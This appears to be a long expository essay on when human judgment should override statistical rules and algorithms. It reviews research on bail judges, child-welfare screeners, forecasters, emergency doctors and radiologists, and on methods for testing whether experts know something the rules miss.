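In the 2005 chapter, Bishop and Trout advise that resistance to overriding a well-tested rule should go "well beyond what intuitively seems reasonable". Their basic reason is that when a more reliable rule and a less reliable person disagree, the rule is more likely to be right. This holds for disagreements as a whole, but not necessarily for every kind. In the invented example, the rule was right in 108 of the 200 disagreements, but in only 4 of the 40 that involved a true exception.

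They allow one general exception, for experts who have a well-supported theory. They call a rule *grounded* if someone can explain why it works. One of their examples is a rule that estimates how far a prostate cancer has spread, using the patient's age, a blood test called PSA, a pathologist's score for the tissue and the appearance of a scan. Doctors understand why the last three are informative but know less about why age is. A doctor with that understanding can sometimes improve on the rule, particularly by using a fact the rule leaves out. For example, the drug finasteride roughly halves PSA levels in many patients, so a doctor who knows that a patient takes it has good reason to distrust a low reading.

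Many rules about human behavior are ungrounded. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which predicts whether violent offenders will commit further violence, adds up points for twelve facts, including the offender's age at the time of the offense, any history of alcohol abuse, and whether the offender was separated from a parent before age sixteen. No well-confirmed theory explains how much each fact adds to the prediction, though people can easily make up a story about why it matters. Bishop and Trout think people should be especially slow to override such rules, because a story about why a particular offender is different is likely to be no better founded than those stories.

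Being able to explain the exception seems to matter more than being able to explain the rule. The sociologist's movie equation may be only a set of correlations, but the broken leg still justifies ignoring it. Bishop and Trout accept this for a rule that a colleague developed to predict whether people convicted of child sexual abuse will reoffend. The colleague agreed that one should always correct the rule if it gives a dead person some chance of reoffending.

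People also want to set a rule aside when they doubt that it applies to a new group. Researchers developed the violence guide with psychiatric patients in Canada and later found that it also worked for other offenders, including some in the United States. Bishop and Trout consider someone who has to assess violent offenders in India, where, as far as they knew, nobody had tested the guide. The guide may well be less accurate there than in Canada, but unaided judgment may be too. Bishop and Trout would use the guide unless there was a specific reason to think that judgment would lose less accuracy.

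They would still prefer to test the guide against expert predictions in the new setting first, if there is time and the stakes are high. They also want users to keep the guide up to date, since changes in policing or housing can change how people behave, and they think this will often do more good than working out when to override it. After a justified override, the person should go back to the rule for the next case, because each departure makes the next one easier. If an exception repeatedly proves correct, it should become part of the rule, as long as the rule stays simple enough to use.

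## What happens when people override rules at work?

People who override rules at work usually know more about each case than the participants in experiments did, and they are accountable for the result. But their overrides are harder to score, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer.

### The selective labels problem

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back for trial and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

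Lenders have the same difficulty. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains it from experience with a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the records showed whether the borrower repaid it, but if the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment to check.

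A researcher could fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, but this takes for granted that the judge's private information is worthless, which is the point in dispute. Suppose two defendants have the same score, and the judge jails the one who has just threatened a witness. The assumption leaves out the threat, so it makes the rule look safer than it is. If the judge instead jails harmless people because of their manner or their tattoos, the assumption makes the rule look more dangerous than it is.

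Researchers can use court schedules to estimate how groups of jailed defendants would have behaved if released, though not how any one defendant would have. In many courts, a defendant's judge depends on who is working that day, so over thousands of cases the lenient and strict judges see much the same mix of people. The lenient judges release many defendants whom the strict ones would jail, and those defendants' records show how such people behave when free.

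### New York's judges and a model of them

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2017) used this approach with records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They built an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The judges never saw the algorithm's predictions, so they were not overriding it, but they were making real decisions about people in their courtrooms.

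The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The judges might have known the risk and accepted it, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared whom stricter and more lenient judges jailed. If stricter judges ranked defendants well, the additional people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have found all their additional detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

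The stricter judges jailed 13 more of every 100 defendants than the most lenient fifth did, and had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. By jailing in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction with only about 6 more detainees per 100 defendants. This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because the additional detainees are all drawn from defendants the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known.

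The study's best-known figures are less certain. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail by about 42% with no more failures to appear. Both estimates involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on the assumption that those people would have behaved like similar defendants who went free. The team got broadly similar results when it assumed that judges knew much more than the records show.

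Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a second algorithm to the judges' own decisions, making it a model of the judge like those in the lens model studies. The model beat the actual judges by a wide margin. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual practice, whether a defendant's appearance or their own mood, did more harm than good on average. Replacing experts with their models gained almost nothing in the lens model collections, but here the gain was large, even though the judges were experienced and doing their normal work.

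### Overrides by 62 bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who received an algorithm's advice. The judges handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. They received a report scoring each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail only for defendants with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of the total. Judges could override it for any reason. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

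A judge might override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or simply because she prefers to jail more people, or fewer. To separate these motives, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how the 85% with the lowest scores would have behaved. If the judge differs from the algorithm only in strictness, the two misconduct rates will be the same. (Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.)

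Some of those low-scoring defendants went to jail, so the team again relied on the near-random assignment of judges. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted the share each judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The misconduct rate at that point is their estimate for the whole group.

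In the working paper, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. In the published article, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) also report the 90% and 10% figures, and describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

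The algorithm would have released about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%, so the two can be compared directly. About 16% of all the defendants the judges released committed misconduct, but only about 14% of those the algorithm would also have released. The judges jailed the other 12% of the algorithm's choices, so their behavior if released is unknown. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the algorithm would have done as badly as the judges only if about 27% of this jailed group had committed misconduct, nearly twice the rate of the algorithm's choices who went free. Judges who were good at spotting hidden dangers might have picked out such a group. The extended line suggests that they did not, because it puts the rate for all of the algorithm's choices, jailed or free, at 13.8%.

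The comparison with random release looks weaker. Random release would produce the same misconduct rate as among defendants in general, estimated at 14.7% by extending the line. Since the rate for approved defendants was 13.8%, this implies a rate of about 19% for those the algorithm recommended jailing. But the ones judges released from that group had a rate of about 29%, so the ones who stayed in jail would need a rate of only about 8%. It is hard to believe that defendants were safest when both the algorithm and a judge decided against release. The true average is probably higher than 14.7%, and if it is one or two points higher, which is within the margin of error, many of these judges did better than random release.

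The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm holds up better. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis without extending the line beyond the most lenient judge, and considered the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of the judges still did worse. The share of judges who did better is less certain. With a standard error of about 6 points, it could be anywhere from almost none to one in five.

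### What the better judges did differently

Luck doesn't fully explain why some judges did better than others. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the first to predict the second. Judges whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's had, on average, an actual rate about 0.7 points above it in the later half.

Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones, so the team compared two broad groups. The "high-skill" group contained every judge with more than a 10% chance of being better than the algorithm. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the other judges was 3.5 points above it.

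The high-skill judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often, and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as prior arrests. When the researchers fitted a model to each group's past decisions, the two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the others did worse than theirs. So the groups differed in how they departed from their usual practice, which suggests that they used private information differently.

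Much of this information was on paper, and was private only because nobody had given it to the algorithm. The report also told the judge the exact charge, where the defendant lived, and whether the court officer who prepared it saw signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes and seldom included any questions from the judge.

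The low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or whose reports noted aggravating factors, both of which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race. The survey is only suggestive because it covered so few judges.

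The low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. They released about 6 fewer defendants in every 100 over the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. High-skill judges hardly changed. Across all the judges, defendants released after such a case did not behave measurably better than usual.

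The evidence that the better judges succeeded because of private information is incomplete. When the researchers added the reports' other facts to their model of the high-skill judges, the model explained only about 0.1 points of the 1.5-point advantage. These judges may have used tacit knowledge to read the reports more shrewdly than a list of coded facts can capture. But they also ordered drug and alcohol treatment, supervision and no-contact conditions more often, and relied less on money bail. If treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of the advantage came from helping the people they released rather than from making better decisions about whom to release.

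The judges' experience, party, gender, race and legal training had no clear relation to how well they performed. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics and could easily be due to chance.

### A trial that seems to favor the judge

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, appears to have had the opposite result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from 1,891 first arrests. A judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random half of the cases, the judge also saw scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used points system based on age and criminal history.

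The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had. The recommendations had some influence, but they did not detectably reduce the judge's mistakes. Random assignment makes this comparison possible despite the missing outcomes. The two halves contained about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature, so that unknown share cancels out when researchers subtract one half's results from the other's.

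Following the recommendation every time would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, both on missed court dates and on new violent crime. But the system recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, without its help, imposed it in 25%. Only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, and when the outcome is so rare, nearly every order for cash bail counts as a mistake, so whoever orders it more often will look worse. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones, and the system might have matched the judge with a higher cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured which policy makes fewer mistakes as it stands, which is what a county about to adopt the system unchanged needs to know. Angelova and colleagues measured who ranks defendants better.

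### Managers and doctors

Employers face selective labels too, since they see job outcomes only for the people they hire. In a 2018 article, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. They compared managers who had similar applicant pools. Managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. If the overrides had mostly reflected good private information, those workers should have stayed longer.

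Jason Abaluck and colleagues asked a similar question about patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Guidelines advise doctors which of these patients to treat. A doctor would be right to depart from the guidelines for a patient who stands to gain unusually much or little from treatment. According to Angelova and colleagues, the study found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to gain did not justify most departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But a doctor may have good reasons that never enter the records, such as that the patient keeps falling or refuses the drug.

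Angelova and colleagues also cite a study by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues that points the other way. Doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. They have good reason to want the right treatment and know more than most people about what it is, so some of their departures are probably sensible. But the study compares how often people follow guidelines, which alone cannot show that departing from them makes people healthier.

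### Screeners who were shown the wrong score

A computer error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test of whether people notice when a rule is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on government records, that predicts whether a child will end up in care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of going into care was high enough, the worker could decide against investigating only with a supervisor's approval. Some scores were wrong because the system sometimes read a family's history as zero.

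De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers had taken the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases with a high recalculated risk of going into care, up from 58%, while investigating about the same share of cases overall. But they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the others.

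Their choices also seem to have been right. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low in this range later received services, compared with 15% of the other families. Workers investigated 57% of the cases that wrongly carried the label requiring a supervisor's approval, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. Lower down the scale, they were less consistent about scores that were too high.

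The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the score. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was not. An opinion based on those sources would tend to agree more with the correct score than with the faulty one. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and wonder whether later recruits would do as well.

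The overrides succeeded here, but little of that success depended on knowledge that people can't put into words. The missing history was in a database, and a repaired program could use it. The workers had another way to get the same facts, which is valuable because organizations don't know in advance when their software will fail. The study also mostly measures agreement with the repaired score. Acceptance for services is closer to an independent check, but another social worker makes that decision, and it doesn't show what happened to the child.

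*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of racial disparities at the hotline by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues. They found that relying on the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. This does not show that the workers predicted harm more accurately, though they may have had aims that the score leaves out.

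People do not always catch a rule's mistakes. In an online experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, which Lee and colleagues describe, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. The participants presumably had no case file and no training in the task, which may explain much of the contrast with Allegheny County.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective American university, with 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions season. They built two equally accurate models of the university's past admissions decisions and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Even so, showing officers the more favorable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

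This protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between models. But the officers may have paid little attention to either score, in which case a much better score might not have helped them. We can't tell from the experiment whether the officers used good judgment or were indifferent to the scores, because it had no measure of who deserved admission.

### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

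Individual overrides are easier to judge in sales forecasting, because a company learns what it sold whether or not anyone changed the forecast. In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues reported on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust a computer's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Raising a forecast was less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

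Different causes could explain the difference between large and small changes. A planner who cuts a forecast by half has probably heard something specific, such as that a big customer has gone bankrupt, which resembles a broken-leg exception. A planner who cuts it by 3% may only feel that the figure looks a little high, and changes like that mostly add inconsistency. Forbidding small adjustments could therefore make a company's forecasts more accurate, and would save its planners some time.

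A large change doesn't guarantee a good reason, however, and in yes-or-no decisions every override is the same size. In those decisions, the fact behind the override matters more. The Allegheny workers had a family's history, which was missing from the faulty score and bore directly on the child's risk. The low-skill bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked, but a missing telephone number or another defendant's violent crime was weak evidence about the person in front of them.

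People also override rules, or follow them, for reasons unrelated to the facts of the case. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. Elections can push judges toward jailing people instead. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal, while misconduct barely changed. A judge who knows that a defendant is safe may still jail them if a mistaken release could end the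 judge's career and a mistaken detention could not.

A court that tried to keep the benefits of overrides by allowing only its better judges to make them would have trouble identifying those judges. The 62 judges averaged about 610 cases each over more than three years, which was too few to measure most of them reliably. Finding out which reasons for overriding are good would be easier. If judges had to record the fact behind each override, the court could pool the records of all the judges who gave the same reason. In this city, about 3,300 overrides released someone the algorithm recommended jailing, so the outcomes of those overrides are known. For overrides that sent people to jail, the court would still have to look at what similar defendants did when more lenient judges released them.

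## Can tacit knowledge be used without handing over the decision?

When there is a good reason to override a rule, a court can add it to the rule, but only if someone can state it. Knowledge that people can't put into words may still be usable as a rating. For example, a warden could score every prisoner for effort, and so contribute what they know without making the final decision.

Meehl's position allowed for using tacit knowledge without handing the decision to the clinician. He granted that clinicians may recognize patterns that nobody can state rules for, as people do with faces. He objected to the clinician then weighing the pattern against everything else in the file.

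### People as observers

The standard example is Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, in which a formula made better use of pathologists' observations than the pathologists did. According to Dawes and colleagues, the pathologists scored each slide on nine dimensions they considered relevant. The formula used only those scores, while the pathologists' overall ratings could also reflect anything else they saw. If they noticed anything more, it wasn't enough to make those ratings useful.

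A pathologist may be able to rate how abnormal tissue looks without being able to say why. The nine scores probably contained a good deal of this tacit knowledge.

Interviewers' impressions can be used in the same way. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) analyzes a large set of structured interviews. A formula that combined the interviewers' ratings on separate dimensions predicted the outcome better than their overall judgments did, but using both together was the most accurate. The overall judgments therefore contained information that the separate ratings missed, and they were most useful as one more input.

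In a 2004 article, *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction*, the psychologists Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger argued that the long dispute had given clinicians too little credit as observers. They wanted clinicians to describe patients on well-designed scales and to leave combining those ratings to statistics. On three standard scales of patient functioning, clinicians' ratings of the same patients agree closely, with reliabilities of .85 to .89. In another study, clinicians' ratings of general intelligence correlated at .70 with scores on a full IQ test.

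These figures show that clinicians can observe reliably, at least with a good scale. A hospital would still have to check whether their ratings predict outcomes, because two clinicians who share a mistaken stereotype will also agree with each other.

The same division of labor can help when nobody can check the outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, which they said was more likely to stop an attacker from firing back. Opponents said it would cause worse injuries, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them. As Dawes tells the story, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman first asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. The experts then rated each bullet on its stopping power, its risk of serious injury and its risk to bystanders. The bullet that did best on an equally weighted sum of these ratings had more stopping power than the old one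 and was less likely to injure people than either the old one or the police chief's choice. The city council accepted it. The experts supplied knowledge that no politician had, and they no longer had to decide what the police should care about.

### Averaging a manager with a model

A formula can also include a person's overall judgment as a single input, without breaking it into dimensions. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting tasks for which they had forecasts from both a statistical model and a manager. In all five, combining the two forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better single forecast. They describe this as a 16% gain, which implies a rise from about 56% to 65%.

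Their advice was "50% model + 50% manager", which is easy to remember and needs no past data. They assessed it separately, as a rule of thumb, so the 16% gain may not apply to it exactly.

A little algebra shows why a mediocre manager can improve a good model. Suppose the model's forecasts have a correlation of r₁ with the outcome, the manager's have a correlation of r₂, and the two sets of forecasts have a correlation of ρ with each other. If both vary by the same amount, the accuracy of their average is

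(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2ρ)

If the model's accuracy (r₁) is .60, the manager's (r₂) is .50, and their predictions correlate at .50 (ρ), the average has an accuracy of about .64, which is better than the model alone. The average still beats the model as long as the manager's accuracy is above .44. But if the manager's predictions mostly repeat the model's, so that ρ is .80, the manager's accuracy has to be above about .54 for averaging to help.

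Blattberg and Hoch's managers had information that the models lacked, so Dawes and colleagues point out that a model with the same information might have done just as well. This is a fair objection to the claim that managers are better at combining facts. It matters less when a company has no practical way to collect what its managers hear from customers, because their forecasts are the easiest way to get that information into the model.

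Managers' forecasts are often biased too. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* examines why averaging can still work, and splits an expert's forecast into a part that a model of the expert could reproduce and a part that comes from intuition. Weighting the manager's and the model's forecasts equally halves any constant bias in the manager's. It also limits the effect of a single bad forecast, since one that is 20% too high raises the average by only about 10%. If the manager could override the model instead, the full error could end up in the final forecast.

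### How to test whether a person knows something the rule doesn't

Before asking people for their judgments, an organization would want to know whether those judgments add anything to what a rule can predict from the records. Comparing the accuracy of the people and the rule won't answer this. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) imagine an outcome that depends on two quantities, only one of which is recorded. The rule uses the recorded quantity perfectly. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is high or low, and also makes random errors. The rule can easily be more accurate than this expert, even though the expert knows something that no rule could learn from the records.

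An invented example with 200 patients shows how to detect a doctor's tacit knowledge. Half the patients have identical records that suggest low risk, and 20 of these 100 are ill. The other half have identical records that suggest high risk, and 80 of them are ill. Any rule based on the records has to treat all the patients in each half alike, but the doctor has also talked to them.

| | Low-risk records (100 patients) | High-risk records (100 patients) |
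|---|---|---|
| Doctor says "ill" | 40 patients, of whom 12 are ill (30%) | 70 patients, of whom 60 are ill (86%) |
| Doctor says "well" | 60 patients, of whom 8 are ill (13%) | 30 patients, of whom 20 are ill (67%) |

The rule calls everyone in the low-risk half well and everyone in the high-risk half ill, so it is right about 160 patients, or 80%. The doctor is right about 134, or 67%. Yet in each half, the patients the doctor calls ill are more likely to be ill than the rest of that half. Nothing in the records accounts for this difference, so the doctor must have learned something from the patients.

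If the hospital cares only about the number of correct diagnoses, this knowledge is useless. A low-risk patient whom the doctor calls ill still has only a 30% chance of being ill, so "well" remains the better guess. But suppose that missing an ill patient is as bad as treating three healthy ones. The hospital should then treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 25%. We can score each policy by adding one point for every needless treatment and three for every ill patient missed:

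- The doctor decides every case: 122 points.
- The rule decides every case: 80 points.
- The hospital treats everyone with a high-risk record, and follows the doctor for the rest: 72 points.

The doctor does much worse than the rule, but the hospital still gets the best results by asking for the doctor's opinion on half of the patients.

Real records are rarely so tidy, so Alur and colleagues use a shuffling test:

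1. Pair up patients whose records are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the mistakes the doctors made about all these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' two decisions, so that each patient gets the one meant for the other. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
5. See how often the shuffled decisions contain as few mistakes as the real ones.

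If the doctors know nothing beyond the records, their real decisions should contain about as many mistakes as a random shuffle of the decisions within each pair of patients. If almost every shuffle has more mistakes, the doctors were picking up differences between patients that weren't in the records. C in the lens model was a similar measure, but it only captured what a weighted sum left out. When the records in each pair are identical, the shuffle test applies to every possible formula based on them.

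### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 people who came to three hospitals' emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor decided whether to admit each one. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as correct if the patient neither died nor had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these bad outcomes.

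They compared the doctors with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which gives each patient 0 to 23 points based on nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. The table shows what would have happened if the hospitals had admitted everyone above a given score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
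| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The gap between 55% and 79% mostly reflects the doctors' caution. A hospital that admitted only patients with scores above 7 would send home more than a quarter of the patients in danger. With a cut-off that caught as many bad outcomes as the doctors did, the score was slightly less accurate than they were.

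The shuffling test used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted only one of the two patients and only one had a bad outcome. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. If they had been guessing, the chance of doing this well would be less than one in ten billion.

This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something that wasn't in the nine facts, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was tacit. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score leaves out. A doctor can ask about those, and a hospital could add the answer to the score as a tenth fact. The test detects private information of any kind, so it can't show whether that information could be written down.

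The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in a hospital bed is easier to operate on than one at home, so admission itself might make urgent treatment more likely. At these hospitals a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether to give that treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

### Chest X-rays that look the same to eight algorithms

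The pairing method doesn't work when records are long or complicated, as X-rays are, because no two patients match. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) instead group cases that a set of algorithms cannot distinguish. Within such a group, each algorithm's predictions have at most a very weak relation to the outcome. The researcher then checks whether a person's judgments have a stronger one.

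They applied this to 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms that had done well in a public competition. The task was to spot a collapsed lung, and the correct answer was taken to be the majority vote of five radiologists. Three other radiologists did about as well overall as the algorithms. But among the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung, the radiologists could distinguish some of those who had one from those who didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

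The same radiologist missed 16% of the collapsed lungs in this group, and the algorithms missed none. It follows from the percentages that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The radiologist therefore corrected 18 of the algorithms' mistakes and added 17 new ones, getting 107 patients right against the algorithms' 106. A second radiologist also got 107 right, and the third got 97.

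As with the invented patients, the radiologists' answers carry information but are too unreliable to serve as final decisions. The chance of a collapsed lung was 79% when the first radiologist said "collapsed" and 49% when the same radiologist said "not collapsed". That difference could help a doctor choose whom to examine further.

These radiologists had seen only the X-rays and had no facts that the algorithms lacked, so their advantage came from how they read the image, a skill very close to the one in Polanyi's X-ray example. This is some of the better evidence in this literature that tacit skill can add to a machine's predictions. It is weakened by the fact that other radiologists supplied the answers treated as correct, so a mistake that radiologists tend to share would count as skill. The algorithms also date from 2021 or earlier, and a better one might have separated the same patients.

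Another test used photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape room puzzle. People guessed from each photograph whether the group had succeeded, while algorithms predicted this from 33 coded features, such as the number of people and their ages. The best formula that Alur and colleagues built was right 72% of the time, and the best group of human judges 67%. The human guesses still predicted success among photographs that the formula couldn't distinguish. People probably had an advantage because they could see the photograph, so they might have added less to an algorithm that worked from the photograph itself.

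### How much the extra knowledge improves decisions

Alur, Raghavan and Shah also prove how much a person's judgment must help. Suppose a researcher fits a simple formula within each group that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment alone. Its average squared error will be lower than that of any algorithm in the set by at least

4 × (covariance of judgment and outcome)²

apart from a small allowance for groups that the algorithms can still tell apart slightly. Fitting a line to the judgments removes an amount of squared error equal to the squared covariance divided by the variance of the judgments. Judgments between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼, and dividing by ¼ is the same as multiplying by 4.

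For the invented patients with low-risk records, the covariance is .12 − (.20 × .40), or .04. The guaranteed gain is .0064, compared with a squared error of .16 without the doctor. The doctor's knowledge is clear from the table, but it reduces the error by only about 4%.

The gain at the real hospitals was similar. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the patients with internal bleeding and sorted them into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. Adding the doctors' decisions reduced the squared error from .1442 to .1362 in 724 patients held back for testing. They report that this improvement was not statistically significant. The margins of error overlap widely, but both methods predicted outcomes for the same patients, so comparing the errors patient by patient would have been a more sensitive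 test.

They then looked for better ways to divide the decisions. For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 2,187 possible policies. One policy automatically admits every patient in the highest-risk group and leaves the rest to the doctors. The doctors had admitted all of those high-risk patients anyway, so the policy produces the same results and gives them 7.6% fewer decisions to make.

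Under another policy, doctors give their judgment on only one group of patients, the one where it added most, and 86% of decisions are automated. This policy catches 97.4% of bad outcomes instead of 99.7%, and needlessly admits 53.6% of the other patients instead of 77%. In a hospital with 1,000 such patients, that would mean about 10 more missed cases and 136 fewer needless admissions. Medical guidelines call for catching at least 99%, so hospitals probably shouldn't adopt this policy. It might also do somewhat worse with new patients, since the researchers chose it for its results on the same 724 people.

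Still, this is a more precise way to defer to people than a general right to override. The hospital leaves the decision to the doctors where it has evidence that their judgment helps.

### When people see the machine's answer and then decide

Most organizations simply show the machine's prediction to a professional and let the professional decide. This should work well if professionals know how much weight to give the prediction, but often they don't.

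Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made them more accurate, but on average the AI predictions did not, even though the system was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions tended to improve the radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain ones tended to reduce it.

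Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight compared with their own, and mistakenly treated the two readings as independent when both came from the same image. If both readings are based on the same faint shadow, their agreement adds much less evidence than a second independent reading would. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the team would assign most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer.

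In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options, as do most of the decisions on which clinical and actuarial methods are compared. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to lower its accuracy.

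These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the averages are weak evidence about any current system. The pattern could still hold, and if it does, better machines will mean more tasks in which a person's corrections make the results worse. But nearly all the experiments let people combine the answers in their heads, so the findings aren't evidence against formulas that use a person's judgment as an input.

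A large Swedish trial shows that people and machines can work well together when someone has planned the division of labor. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. It randomly assigned 53,043 women to breast cancer screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, the system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

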